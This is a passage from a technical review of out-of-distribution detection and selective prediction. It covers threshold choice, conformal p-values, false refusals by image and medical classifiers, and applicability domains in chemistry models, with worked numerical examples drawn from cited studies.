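| Labelled ID and OOD examples for choosing thresholds | Two gates, or a weighted sum with a tuned weight | OOD inputs unlike the examples |
| Unlabelled recordings from the system in use | POSCOD or the loss-based plug-in rule | OOD inputs that are new or very rare in the recordings |
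| A collection of outliers and the means to adapt the network | TrustLoRA | Changes unlike those used in training |

With only ID data, it makes sense to keep MSP or the margin unless a more complicated rule clearly beats it on labelled examples. That comparison tests whether the rule still finds ID mistakes, but not whether it catches OOD inputs. The black-box plug-in rule is harder to recommend here. Its formula is right, but it needs a density ratio that can't be estimated from ID data alone, and it did worse than MSP on three of eight datasets when the substitute for that ratio was poor.

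Recordings from the system in use are the most valuable addition, and they are often easy to collect. They produced the only large improvement on near-OOD inputs in these experiments, although the rules had the advantage of familiar OOD classes. However, POSCOD and the loss-based rule learn to refuse whatever is more common in the recordings than in the training set. If many users send cartoon cats, both rules will become more likely to refuse cartoons, even those the classifier labels correctly. An engineer can check for this by labelling a sample of the refused recordings. If many of the withheld answers are right, adding some labelled cartoons to the ID training set would lower the density ratio of cartoons and let the system answer them.

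## Setting thresholds and counting false refusals

Every scoring rule needs a threshold. The usual method for setting one needs only ID data. An engineer scores ID inputs that the network didn't train on and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. With 1,000 validation photographs of pets, this threshold rejects the 50 least familiar.

A threshold that accepts 95% of the validation set refuses about 5% of ordinary inputs in use, provided that they resemble the validation set. It doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the system answers, because the engineer chose it without using any OOD inputs. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that such thresholds let through 60% to 96% of OOD inputs on OpenOOD, a standard collection of benchmarks. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32%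 to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

### One threshold at two base rates

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, and its threshold passes 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs. The table shows the results when 1% of the inputs are OOD and when 30% are.

| | 1% OOD | 30% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs refused | 495 of 9,900 | 350 of 7,000 |
| OOD inputs refused | 60 of 100 | 1,800 of 3,000 |
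| Share of refusals that fall on ID inputs | 89% | 16% |
| OOD inputs answered | 40 | 1,200 |
| Share of answers given to OOD inputs | 0.4% | 15% |

Both columns use the same score and threshold. When 1% of inputs are OOD, almost nine in ten refusals are of ordinary inputs. As in the earlier example of ten cars among 1,000 pictures, even a score that caught every OOD input would hardly lower that share. When 30% of inputs are OOD, most refusals are of OOD inputs, but about one in seven of the answers given is also for an OOD input.

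A refused ID input is a false refusal only if the withheld answer was correct. If the classifier would have labelled 60% of the 495 refused ID inputs correctly, 297 of them are false refusals, and the other 198 refusals prevented mistakes. Some of the 60 refused OOD inputs may also be false refusals. If half of them were cartoon cats that the classifier recognised, the total would rise to 327.

An engineer can control false refusals more directly by using only correctly classified validation inputs to set the threshold. Xia and Bouganis did this in the comparison described earlier. Every score withheld 5% of the right answers, but MSP withheld far more of the wrong ones than the residual score did.

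### Whether thresholds carry over

An engineer can tune the threshold on OOD examples, but the OOD inputs that arrive later may be different. In the test on handwritten digits mentioned in the previous section, Li and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-100 and chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The confidence score was MSP, and the OOD score was ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before the network computes its logits.

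| Rule | F1 with thresholds carried over | F1 with thresholds tuned on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| OOD score only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The choice of thresholds mattered more than the choice of rule. Adding a second score to the better single one gained 1.1 points, but the two-gate rule lost 5.9 points when its thresholds were carried over. A well-placed threshold on the OOD score alone did better than using both scores with carried-over thresholds.

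The carried-over thresholds were too strict. The MSP threshold was 0.927, while the best value for the test set was 0.371, and the ReAct threshold was also too high. Lowering both could raise F1 only by accepting enough additional correct predictions, so the loss came from false refusals. The thresholds were probably too strict because CIFAR-10 images resemble the ID data and therefore need a higher confidence threshold to reject than digits do. This result comes from one network and one pair of OOD datasets, so the size of the loss may not be typical.

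*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* studied the same problem on a larger scale, with 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image datasets, two networks and four scores: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a check on whether an input's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. It tested each monitor on nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images from new classes, three were covariate shifts (changed brightness, pixelation and blur), and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause a mistake. The monitors had to refuse wrong predictions and accept right ones, wherever the input came from.

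The researchers tuned each threshold on four sets of data: ID inputs alone, ID inputs with the threat that the monitor would later face, ID inputs with the other eight threats, and ID inputs with all nine. They first chose the threshold with the highest F1, this time counting refused mistakes as true positives. In 116 of 864 runs, the monitor then refused every test input. This can happen when most predictions in the tuning data are wrong. If 80% are wrong, refusing everything gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%.

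They therefore tried two alternatives. One was to balance the tuning data by repeating examples of whichever kind of prediction, right or wrong, was rarer. The other was to maximise the g-mean, which is the square root of

share of wrong predictions refused × share of right predictions accepted.

Refusing everything makes the second share zero, so the g-mean is zero too.

Thresholds worked best when tuned with the threat the monitor would face, and adding other threats made them worse. When that threat was unknown, tuning on in-distribution data alone with the g-mean gave better g-mean scores on the test data than adding unrelated threats did. The F1 scores did not differ significantly from the best obtained with unrelated threats. Collecting an arbitrary set of unusual images to tune a threshold therefore seems to be wasted effort.

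The study also tested the usual threshold, which here accepts 95% of correct predictions in the tuning data. It led to fewer false refusals than a g-mean threshold but missed more mistakes, and it did worse on both F1 and g-mean. The statistical tests behind these findings show which method tended to do better across 216 cases, but not how large the difference was.

One of the study's examples, the Mahalanobis score on a CIFAR-10 network under an adversarial attack, gives an idea of the possible size. The researchers chose it partly because the results varied so much.

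| Tuning data and measure | Wrong predictions refused | Right predictions refused | Share of refusals that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID only, balanced F1 | 97% | 45% | 58% |
| ID only, g-mean | 91% | 32% | 51% |
| ID and the same attack, g-mean | 88% | 29% | 49% |
| ID and other threats, g-mean | 61% | 16% | 43% |

The score had an AUROC of 85% in every row, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC would show no difference between these systems, even though the system in the first row would withhold nearly three times as many right answers as the one in the last.

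### Conformal p-values

A threshold that passes 95% of a validation set passes only roughly 95% of future ID inputs. Conformal p-values turn this into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to use them for detecting outliers. An engineer sets aside n ID inputs for calibration, and for each new input the system computes

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that look at least as unfamiliar) / (n + 1).

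If 29 of 999 calibration photographs look at least as unfamiliar as the new one, p is 30/1,000, or 0.03. A system that refuses inputs with p at or below 0.05 would refuse the new photograph.

Such a system is guaranteed to refuse an ID input with a probability of at most 5%. If the new photograph is ID, nothing distinguishes it from the calibration photographs, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 and has a 5% chance of being one of the 50 least familiar. The guarantee requires that the calibration inputs come from the same distribution as future ID inputs and that the engineer did not use them to train the score. It holds for any network and any OOD inputs, however poor the score is.

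This guarantee doesn't cover OOD inputs. If the score can't distinguish cars from pets, the system will refuse only about 5% of the cars. Bates and colleagues call a refused ID input a "false positive", whereas Vishwakarma and colleagues use the term for an accepted OOD input, so a guarantee on the false positive rate covers opposite errors in the two papers.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually few odd photographs, and the system will then refuse too many ID inputs for as long as it uses that set. Bates and colleagues use a known formula for how much the true rate varies between calibration sets. For a 5% target, it gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration inputs and 0.7 points with 1,000.

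They also developed adjusted p-values for engineers who need a guarantee for their own calibration set. The limit then holds for that set at every threshold at once, with a probability of, say, 90%. The adjustment raises the p-values, so at any given threshold the system refuses less often and misses more OOD inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs, for example, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

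None of this solves the problem in the base-rate example, where the system refused only 5% of ID inputs but those inputs made up 89% of its refusals. To limit that share, known as the false discovery rate, Bates and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of inputs. The system sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × target rate / batch size, and refuses the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

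Suppose a batch of ten inputs has p-values of 0.002, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.045, with the other six above 0.2, and the target is 10%. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the system refuses the first three inputs. A fixed threshold of 0.05 would have refused four. When OOD inputs are rare, few p-values are very small, so the procedure requires a smaller p-value to refuse an input.

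All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure's guarantee holds despite this dependence, although the guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. Some other methods become invalid. Fisher's test, which combines the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but with large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, it does so 20.5% of the time.

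The procedure needs a large calibration set when OOD inputs are rare. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. For a batch of 10,000 and a target of 10%, the system must refuse either nothing or at least 100 inputs. If only 100 of the 10,000 are OOD, it will refuse nothing unless the score separates them almost perfectly from the rest.

The false discovery rate also differs from the share of refusals that are false. A blurred cat that the classifier would have called a rabbit counts as a false discovery, although refusing it did no harm. A cartoon cat that the classifier would have labelled correctly counts as a success, although refusing it withheld a correct answer. Calibrating on correctly classified inputs fixes the first problem, because the 5% limit then applies to correct answers on ID inputs, but not the second, because the calibration set still contains no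 cartoons.

### Prediction sets that can be empty

A single threshold for all classes can refuse too many photographs from some of them. If rabbits make up 5% of the photographs, a threshold that passes 95% of pets could refuse every rabbit. Guan and Tibshirani (2019) avoid this in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* by calibrating each class separately. Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), returns a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. It compares a new photograph with held-out photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits in turn, and keeps every class for which the new one isn't too unusual. A blurred cat might get the set "cat or rabbit". A car should get an empty set, which is a refusal.

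The guarantee is that inputs from each class get a set containing that class at least 95% of the time, or at whatever other level the engineer chooses. On average, the system therefore wrongly refuses at most 5% each of cats, dogs and rabbits. This holds even if the class proportions change in use, as long as each class still looks as it did in training. Cartoon cats break this assumption, and Guan and Tibshirani leave even small changes in appearance to future work.

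To score an input for a class, BCOPS trains a classifier to separate examples of that class from unlabelled inputs collected in use. An input gets a low score if it is much more common in the unlabelled data than in the class. In a simulation where a third of the test inputs were outliers, BCOPS returned an empty set for 84% of them. Sets based only on how common an input is within each class were empty for 46% of outliers, and sets based only on comparisons between the known classes were empty for 20%.

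Guan and Tibshirani also tested BCOPS on records of network connections, with normal traffic and two kinds of attack as the known classes. About 3.5% of the test connections were new kinds of attack. An ordinary random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, labelled more than half of these new attacks as normal. BCOPS refused 97.3% of the new attacks, or 8,581 connections. The published rates imply that it also refused about 140 connections of known types. Nearly all of these were false refusals, since the random forest would have labelled all but about three correctly, but they made up less than 2% of all refusals.

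This unusually good result was obtained under favourable conditions. The new attacks were easy to separate from familiar traffic, which allowed a limit of 0.05% on wrongly excluded connections instead of the usual 5%. The unlabelled data also contained the same kinds of new attack as the test, an advantage POSCOD had too.

An engineer can also use unlabelled data to estimate what share of OOD inputs a system refuses. Suppose the system refuses 2,150 of 10,000 inputs and is known to refuse 5% of ID inputs, and the engineer estimates that 7,000 of the inputs are ID. About 350 of the refusals should then be of ID inputs, which leaves about 1,800 refusals among the 3,000 OOD inputs, or 60%. The number of ID inputs is hard to estimate. Guan and Tibshirani's method for estimating it assumes that each known class has some typical inputs that no outlier resembles. This assumption is least likely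 to hold for near-OOD inputs.

### Thresholds updated from human labels

Conformal methods limit how often the system refuses ID inputs. In some settings, such as medical diagnosis, it may be more important to limit how many OOD inputs the system answers, which requires labelled OOD inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues collect them while the system is in use. At first the system refuses everything, and an expert labels each input as ID or OOD. As labels accumulate, the system lowers its threshold and starts to answer familiar inputs. Experts still label every refused input and check a random sample of the accepted ones (20% in the experiments).

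These spot checks let the system estimate how many OOD inputs it has answered. Suppose experts have found 190 OOD inputs among the refusals and 2 more in the spot checks. Each of those 2 stands for 5, so the system has probably answered about 10 OOD inputs out of 200, or 5%. The system then adds a margin for uncertainty to this estimate and chooses the lowest threshold at which the total is within the limit. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for only a single check, but the system makes a new check after every input. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore derived a wider margin that holds for all thresholds and, after an initial period, at all times.

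With this margin, the share of OOD inputs that the system answers stays below the limit with a probability the user chooses. The guarantee assumes that the experts' labels are right and that the kinds of OOD input don't change. It doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the time needed to reach a usable threshold does. In a simulation with a 5% limit, the system had to refuse the first 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD, and the first 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 350 OOD inputs, so with 1% OOD the experts would have to label around 35,000 inputs before the system answered any. The margin in the proof is wider than the one used in the experiments and would have taken even longer.

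The method doesn't limit the share of ID inputs refused, which depends on how well the score separates ID from OOD inputs. In the simulation, scores were normally distributed with a mean of 5.5 for ID inputs and −6 for OOD inputs, and a standard deviation of 4 for both. Accepting only 5% of OOD inputs means refusing about 11% of ID inputs. If the mean OOD score rises to −5, the same threshold accepts about 8% of OOD inputs, and returning to 5% means refusing about 16% of ID inputs.

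After such a change, old labels make the system slow to react. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore tested versions that use only the most recent OOD labels. With fewer labels, it adapts faster but there is more uncertainty, so the system has to keep a stricter threshold. A more cautious option is to refuse everything again once the estimate shows that the limit no longer holds.

*ASAT* also uses the labels to retrain the score. Whenever the experts have found enough new OOD inputs, the system trains a small network on the classifier's features to accept as many ID inputs as possible while refusing the OOD ones. In tests that started from the energy score and kept the same kinds of OOD input throughout, retraining eventually raised the share of ID inputs accepted by more than 40% compared with updating the threshold alone. Retraining also made the system more specialised. When the OOD images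 changed from scenes to CIFAR-100 photographs, retrained scores at first let through more of the new images than the fixed score did, but soon recovered.

The formal guarantee for *ASAT* covers a more careful version than the one tested. The guaranteed version sets the threshold using only labels collected after the latest retraining, because a score looks better than it is on the examples used to train it. The tested version used all the labels and a narrower margin. In experiments on a few image datasets, it kept accepted OOD inputs below 5% when the OOD data stayed the same. Yamada and colleagues note that they didn't test covariate shift and that experts' labels may contain errors.

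Under covariate shift, what the system refuses depends on what the experts are asked. If they label cartoon cats as OOD, the system will learn to refuse them, as POSCOD can. An engineer could instead ask the experts whether the classifier's prediction is right. In principle, the same calculation would then limit the share of wrong predictions that the system lets through, and the engineer could also use the labels to count false refusals.

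## How often flagged predictions are right and unflagged ones wrong

An engineer can estimate what share of the withheld predictions were right, and what share of the delivered ones were wrong, by labeling a sample of refused and accepted inputs. Few studies of OOD detection report either figure, but several publish enough data to calculate them. In these studies, the share of withheld predictions that were right ranges from none to nearly all, depending on the kind of shift and how accurate the model was to begin with.

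### What a perfect detector would get wrong

Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly, so scope differs between models. If two pet classifiers label a cartoon cat differently, the cartoon is in scope for at most one of them, but whether it is OOD doesn't depend on either classifier.

Researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which refuses every OOD input and passes every in-distribution (ID) input, by using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. They tested it on 54 combinations of network and OOD data, including new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. In at least half of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes, because the network also misclassified some ID images. It missed more under covariate shift and attack, where it also refused many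 correct predictions.

In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers brightened the images by three increasing amounts, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The table shows the results of applying a perfect detector to 10,000 ordinary images mixed with 10,000 OOD ones.

| OOD images | Mistakes prevented | Right answers withheld | Mistakes delivered |
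|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 10,000 | 0 | 630 |
| Strongest brightening | 6,210 | 3,790 | 630 |
| Medium brightening | 4,480 | 5,520 | 630 |
| Mildest brightening | 1,960 | 8,040 | 630 |

With the mildest brightening, four out of five refusals would be false, even though the detector makes no errors at its own task.

The share of mistakes a detector misses also depends on how many of the inputs are OOD. In the first row, the detector misses 630 of 10,630 mistakes, or 6%. If only 1% of 10,000 inputs came from new classes, the network would make about 624 mistakes on ID inputs and 100 on OOD ones, and the same detector would miss 86% of them. When OOD inputs are rare, most mistakes happen on ID inputs, and OOD detectors aren't designed to find those mistakes.

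Real monitors make both kinds of error more often. Guérin and colleagues tested a simple version of Outside-the-Box, which refuses an input if its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. Averaged over the 54 combinations, 32% of the predictions it withheld were right, and it let through 25% of the network's mistakes. Excluding misclassified training images from the boxes reduced the missed mistakes to 23% without noticeably increasing the share of false refusals. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but such images tend to be outliers, so a few can make a box much larger.

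An OOD benchmark can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong monitor. Of the six monitors the researchers compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most mistakes, but it didn't stand out at catching OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when they measured the mistakes caught.

### Why tests with new classes cannot answer the question

Suppose a benchmark tests pet classifiers on a mix of pet photographs and pictures of cars. Any prediction for a car is wrong, so none of the refused OOD inputs can have a right prediction, whichever classifier and score the system uses. The system can withhold right answers only on the pet photographs, and the usual threshold limits refusals there to about 5%. The benchmark measures how many cars the system refuses. It has no cartoon cats or other unusual inputs that the classifier might label correctly, so it can't show how many refusals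 of such inputs would be false in use.

Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, tested one refusal rule on both kinds of shift. They trained a committee of 16 networks on CIFAR-10 and refused an input when the networks disagreed too much. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the committee's average probabilities minus the average entropy of its members. This measure is zero if two networks both give an image a 50% chance of being a cat and 50% of being a dog, because they agree even though each is uncertain. It is high if one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog". Jung and Lau chose a threshold on a mixture of ordinary and adversarially altered images, aiming for 95% accuracy on the accepted ones, then kept it fixed.

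The committee withheld its predictions for 86.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 90.3% of house-number images. Neither set contains any CIFAR-10 class, so every prediction was wrong, whether the committee withheld or delivered it. The rates are useful, but these sets can't show whether withheld predictions are wrong more often than delivered ones.

### Refusals under increasing corruption

CIFAR-10-C does allow that comparison. It contains CIFAR-10 test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as changes in contrast, each at five levels of severity. The correct label stays the same. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and is approximate, because Jung and Lau averaged each figure separately over the 15 corruptions.

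| Severity | Refused | Accuracy before refusal | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on refused images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1% | 90.7% | 99.0% | about 76% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 88.0% | 98.5% | about 74% |
| 3 | 49.9% | 84.2% | 97.7% | about 71% |
| 4 | 57.9% | 78.9% | 96.5% | about 66% |
| 5 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 93.6% | about 58% |

Even at the highest severity, only 6.4% of the predictions for accepted images were wrong, compared with 30.3% if the system had answered for every image. By the same calculation, the committee flagged about 93% of its wrong predictions at every severity.

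Most of the withheld predictions were right at every severity. The committee withheld about 29% of its right answers at severity 1 and about 57% at severity 5. By Chow's rule, refusing a group of inputs with 76% accuracy is worthwhile only if a refusal is less than about a quarter as bad as a mistake. At severity 5 the limit rises to about two-fifths. These limits are based on average accuracy, and the refused images closest to the threshold were probably easier than the rest, so a looser threshold might recover many right answers at little risk.

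The threshold was strict partly because some of the images used to set it were strongly attacked. Jung and Lau also tried a looser threshold, set so that a smaller committee would accept about 90% of ordinary images. With this threshold, the committee of 16 refused 12.4% of ordinary, unshifted test images, and about 68% of the withheld predictions were right.

An OOD benchmark would understate how useful disagreement is in the same system. At severity 1, disagreement separated corrupted images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 59%, which is close to guessing. Yet using it to withhold predictions raised accuracy on the accepted images from 90.7% to 99.0%, because mild corruption has little effect on the classifier's accuracy and the score was tracking something that affects it more.

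Agreement can also be badly misleading. At the looser threshold, the smaller committee of eight ordinary networks accepted 91% of images that an attacker had altered to produce a chosen wrong label, but was right on only 19% of those. The attack targeted the average of these eight networks, so it pushed them towards the same mistake. Adding eight networks trained on weakly attacked images cut acceptance to 35% and raised accuracy on the accepted images to 47%, which is still far too low to rely on.

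A system that refuses to classify an image can still pass it to other models. Jung and Lau tested this on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, sending the refused ones to four further networks trained on such refusals. The published averages imply that accuracy on the refused images rose from about 43% to 80%. The test used the same kinds of attack as the training, so the result is weak evidence of how well this would work on new kinds of attack.

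### Should a corrupted image count as OOD?

Papers disagree on whether "OOD" includes covariate shift, which affects how a benchmark would score these refusals. *COOkeD* (2025) and one of the tests in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treat shifted images as ID, while *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) rewards detectors for flagging them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends flagging, arguing that a shift can make the task ill-posed even though the classes haven't changed. For example, if a photograph is too dark for anyone to tell a cat from a dog, training the classifier to answer anyway is a mistake.

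That is a good argument for refusing some shifted inputs, but it doesn't justify counting every refusal as a success. At severity 5, about 58% of the committee's refusals withheld a right answer and about 42% prevented a mistake. A benchmark that labels corrupted images OOD would count all of these refusals as successes, while one that labels them ID would count them all as false alarms. The dataset already has the class labels needed to tell these cases apart. They help less with the very dark photograph, where a right answer may be luck, but accuracy over many such photographs would show whether the classifier was guessing.

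### New places and new styles

Besides artificial corruption, covariate shift includes changes of place or style. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) studied how classifiers handle familiar classes under these changes. One of its six datasets, PACS, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. A network trained on the other three styles and tested on cartoons correctly labelled all nine of the example images with the most familiar KNN scores, but only two of the nine with the least familiar scores.

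The full study covered 32 such tasks, nine classifiers and nine scores, with each threshold set to accept 95% of ID validation images. The researchers call the accepted inputs the "competence region". They report how many images from the new setting fall inside it and how much accuracy improves when the system answers only those. We can use these two figures to estimate the gap in accuracy between answered and refused images. For example, if answering only 80% of images raises accuracy by 6 points, accuracy must be 30 points lower on the refused 20% than on the answered images. The estimates in the last column are rough because the published figures are medians over many tasks and classifiers.

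| Dataset | Score | Images answered | Gain in accuracy | Gap between answered and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (styles) | KNN | 66% | 11 points | about 32 points |
| PACS (styles) | MSP | 84% | 7 points | about 44 points |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | KNN | 82% | 8 points | about 44 points |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | MSP | 84% | 8 points | about 50 points |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | KNN | 37% | 32 points | about 51 points |
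| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | MSP | 85% | 4 points | about 27 points |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | KNN | 28% | 4 points | about 6 points |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | MSP | 60% | 4 points | about 10 points |

On the wildlife photographs, KNN was clearly the better choice. It flagged nearly two-thirds of the images from a new camera location, and the classifier's predictions were far less accurate on these than on the images it left unflagged. MSP flagged only 15%, and accuracy on the rest was 38 points below the classifier's in-distribution accuracy.

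On the car interiors, KNN refused even more predictions (72%, compared with 63%), but the withheld predictions were only slightly less accurate than the delivered ones. ID accuracy on this dataset seems to have been close to 100%, so most of the withheld answers were probably right. The same score with the same kind of threshold therefore prevented many mistakes in one new setting and mostly discarded correct answers in another. An engineer could not distinguish these two cases from the refusal rates alone.

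A threshold that suits ID data doesn't guarantee that accepted predictions will be as accurate as they are on ID data. Even with KNN, median accuracy inside the competence region was 6 to 13 points below ID accuracy on four of the six datasets. Müller and colleagues tried to correct this by learning from ID data how the chance of a mistake rises with the score, then setting the threshold to match ID accuracy. With ViM, the accepted predictions usually reached that accuracy, but few inputs were accepted. The maximum logit accepted more inputs but often fell short of ID accuracy, especially on the wildlife photographs, because the relationship between score and error differed from the one learned on ID data.

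When the researchers also mixed in images from unknown classes, up to 25% of the total, refusing inputs improved accuracy more, as expected. The benefit grew most with ViM and much less with MSP and maximum logit. Training methods designed to make classifiers robust to new settings did not consistently make the accepted predictions more accurate than ordinary training did.

### How the best score changes with the kind of shift

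Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores and OOD scores on six image datasets with several kinds of shift, including sub-class shift, in which a known class appears in a form missing from training, such as a new breed of rabbit. They report the average risk (AURC) for each score. In the new-class tests they left out misclassified ID images so that these wouldn't obscure how well a score handles the new classes.

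The table gives results for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Lower values are better. Values can be compared only within a row, because the proportion of unanswerable images differs between tests.

| Training data and test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, new sub-classes | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
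| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.470 |
| Wildlife photographs, new locations | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| Wildlife photographs, new classes | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.360 |

With new sub-classes of CIFAR-100, an average of 7% of the delivered predictions were wrong when MSP was used to choose which to withhold, and 16% when Mahalanobis distance was used. A new breed of rabbit is unfamiliar, so its distance score is high and the prediction is withheld, even though the classifier may well label it correctly as a rabbit. Mahalanobis distance was slightly better on the CIFAR-10 classes, but not on the wildlife photographs.

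Across the benchmark, softmax-based confidence was best or close to best on everything except new classes. OOD scores did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data. Müller and colleagues' results only partly agree, since KNN did much better than MSP on their wildlife photographs. However, they measured accuracy at a single threshold set on ID data, and MSP withheld very few predictions at that threshold. When they compared scores at matching levels of coverage on PACS and the wildlife photographs, ViM and the maximum logit performed similarly. Some of the apparent advantage of distance scores may therefore come from withholding more predictions rather than from better selecting which ones to withhold.

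Rounding can also make MSP look worse than it is. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they may round a probability very close to 1 up to exactly 1, and MSP then can't rank those predictions against each other. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this affected 82% of the transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. An engineer comparing MSP with an OOD score should rule out this problem first.

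### Refusals of ordinary medical images

When OOD inputs are rare, the results on ordinary inputs matter most. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images without adding OOD data. None consistently beat MSP, including some that earlier work had found to be better at detecting OOD inputs. Averaging several networks made the predictions more accurate but didn't consistently make the scores better at ranking right predictions above wrong ones.

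When the system withheld 20% of the right predictions, the scores still missed a very high share of the mistakes on most datasets. The researchers' accuracy figures also put a lower limit on how many of the withheld predictions were right. The limit in the table is based on the generous assumption that the score catches every mistake.

| Images | Accuracy | Right answers withheld per 1,000 images | Mistakes per 1,000 images | Withheld predictions that were right |
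|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT slices | 90.2% | 180 | 98 | at least 65% |
| Bowel tissue | 83.8% | 168 | 162 | at least 51% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.0% | 148 | 260 | at least 36% |
| Kidney cells | 66.3% | 133 | 337 | at least 28% |

If the score caught only half of the mistakes on the CT slices, the share of false refusals would rise from 65% to 79%. The most accurate classifier has the highest share because it makes the fewest mistakes to catch. Improving a classifier without changing the false-alarm rate should therefore raise the share of false refusals, even though the system as a whole becomes safer.

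### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have faced the same problem with models that predict a compound's properties from its structure. A model's applicability domain is the range of compounds for which its predictions are considered reliable. A compound outside the domain gets a warning or no prediction. Chemists often measure a compound's properties after predicting them, so their studies can directly compare accuracy inside and outside the domain.

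Predictions are usually better inside a model's domain than outside it. *Developing predictive models for µ opioid receptor binding* reports higher accuracy inside the domain for all its models. In *ERβ-Score*, which ranks possible drugs by their activity at an oestrogen receptor, the AUROC was 87% for the 316 test compounds inside the domain and 41% for the 23 outside. The model did no better than guessing on the compounds outside, although 23 are too few for a precise estimate.

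Some of these comparisons are partly circular. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* reports a typical error of 0.435 log units for 199 compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for 13 outside it, or roughly a factor of 3 compared with a factor of 9. Nine of the 13 were outside because their structures were unusual, but the other four had ordinary structures and were excluded because the model's predictions for them were badly wrong. Excluding compounds for large errors guarantees larger errors outside the domain, and it can't be done for a new compound whose permeability hasn't been measured.

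The term "out-of-domain" sometimes refers to low confidence rather than unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* applies it to compounds with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Like MSP, this criterion is based on confidence, so a very unusual compound can go unflagged if its predicted probability is outside that range.

*A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data* (Ay-Albrecht, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete count. Its model, which predicts whether a chemical acts on thyroid hormone receptors, got 12 of 1,812 new compounds wrong. A distance rule first removed compounds unlike anything in the training set. A further check marked a prediction unreliable if the compound had no close relative in the training set, if the model had got a close relative wrong, or if the relatives' known results contradicted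 the prediction.

| Compounds | Number | Wrong predictions | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 111 | 0 | 100% |
| Inside, marked unreliable | 184 | 7 | 96.2% |
| Inside, marked reliable | 1,517 | 5 | 99.7% |

All 111 predictions that the distance rule withheld were right. The reliability check withheld another 184, and these were wrong more than ten times as often as the predictions it kept, but 177 of them were still right. In total, the system withheld 295 predictions, seven of which were wrong.

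Most chemicals don't act on the receptors, so a model that always answered "inactive" would have been right about 96% of the time. The share of active compounds detected is therefore a better test than overall accuracy. Ay-Albrecht and colleagues report that withholding some predictions raised this share from 88% to 92%, but the 92% counts only compounds that still received a prediction. The number of active compounds correctly identified fell from 71 of 81 to about 60, because the system also withheld some correct predictions. A regulator could still find those compounds by testing every compound without a prediction in a laboratory, but would miss more active compounds than before by treating a withheld prediction as "no concern".

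### Materials and numerical predictions

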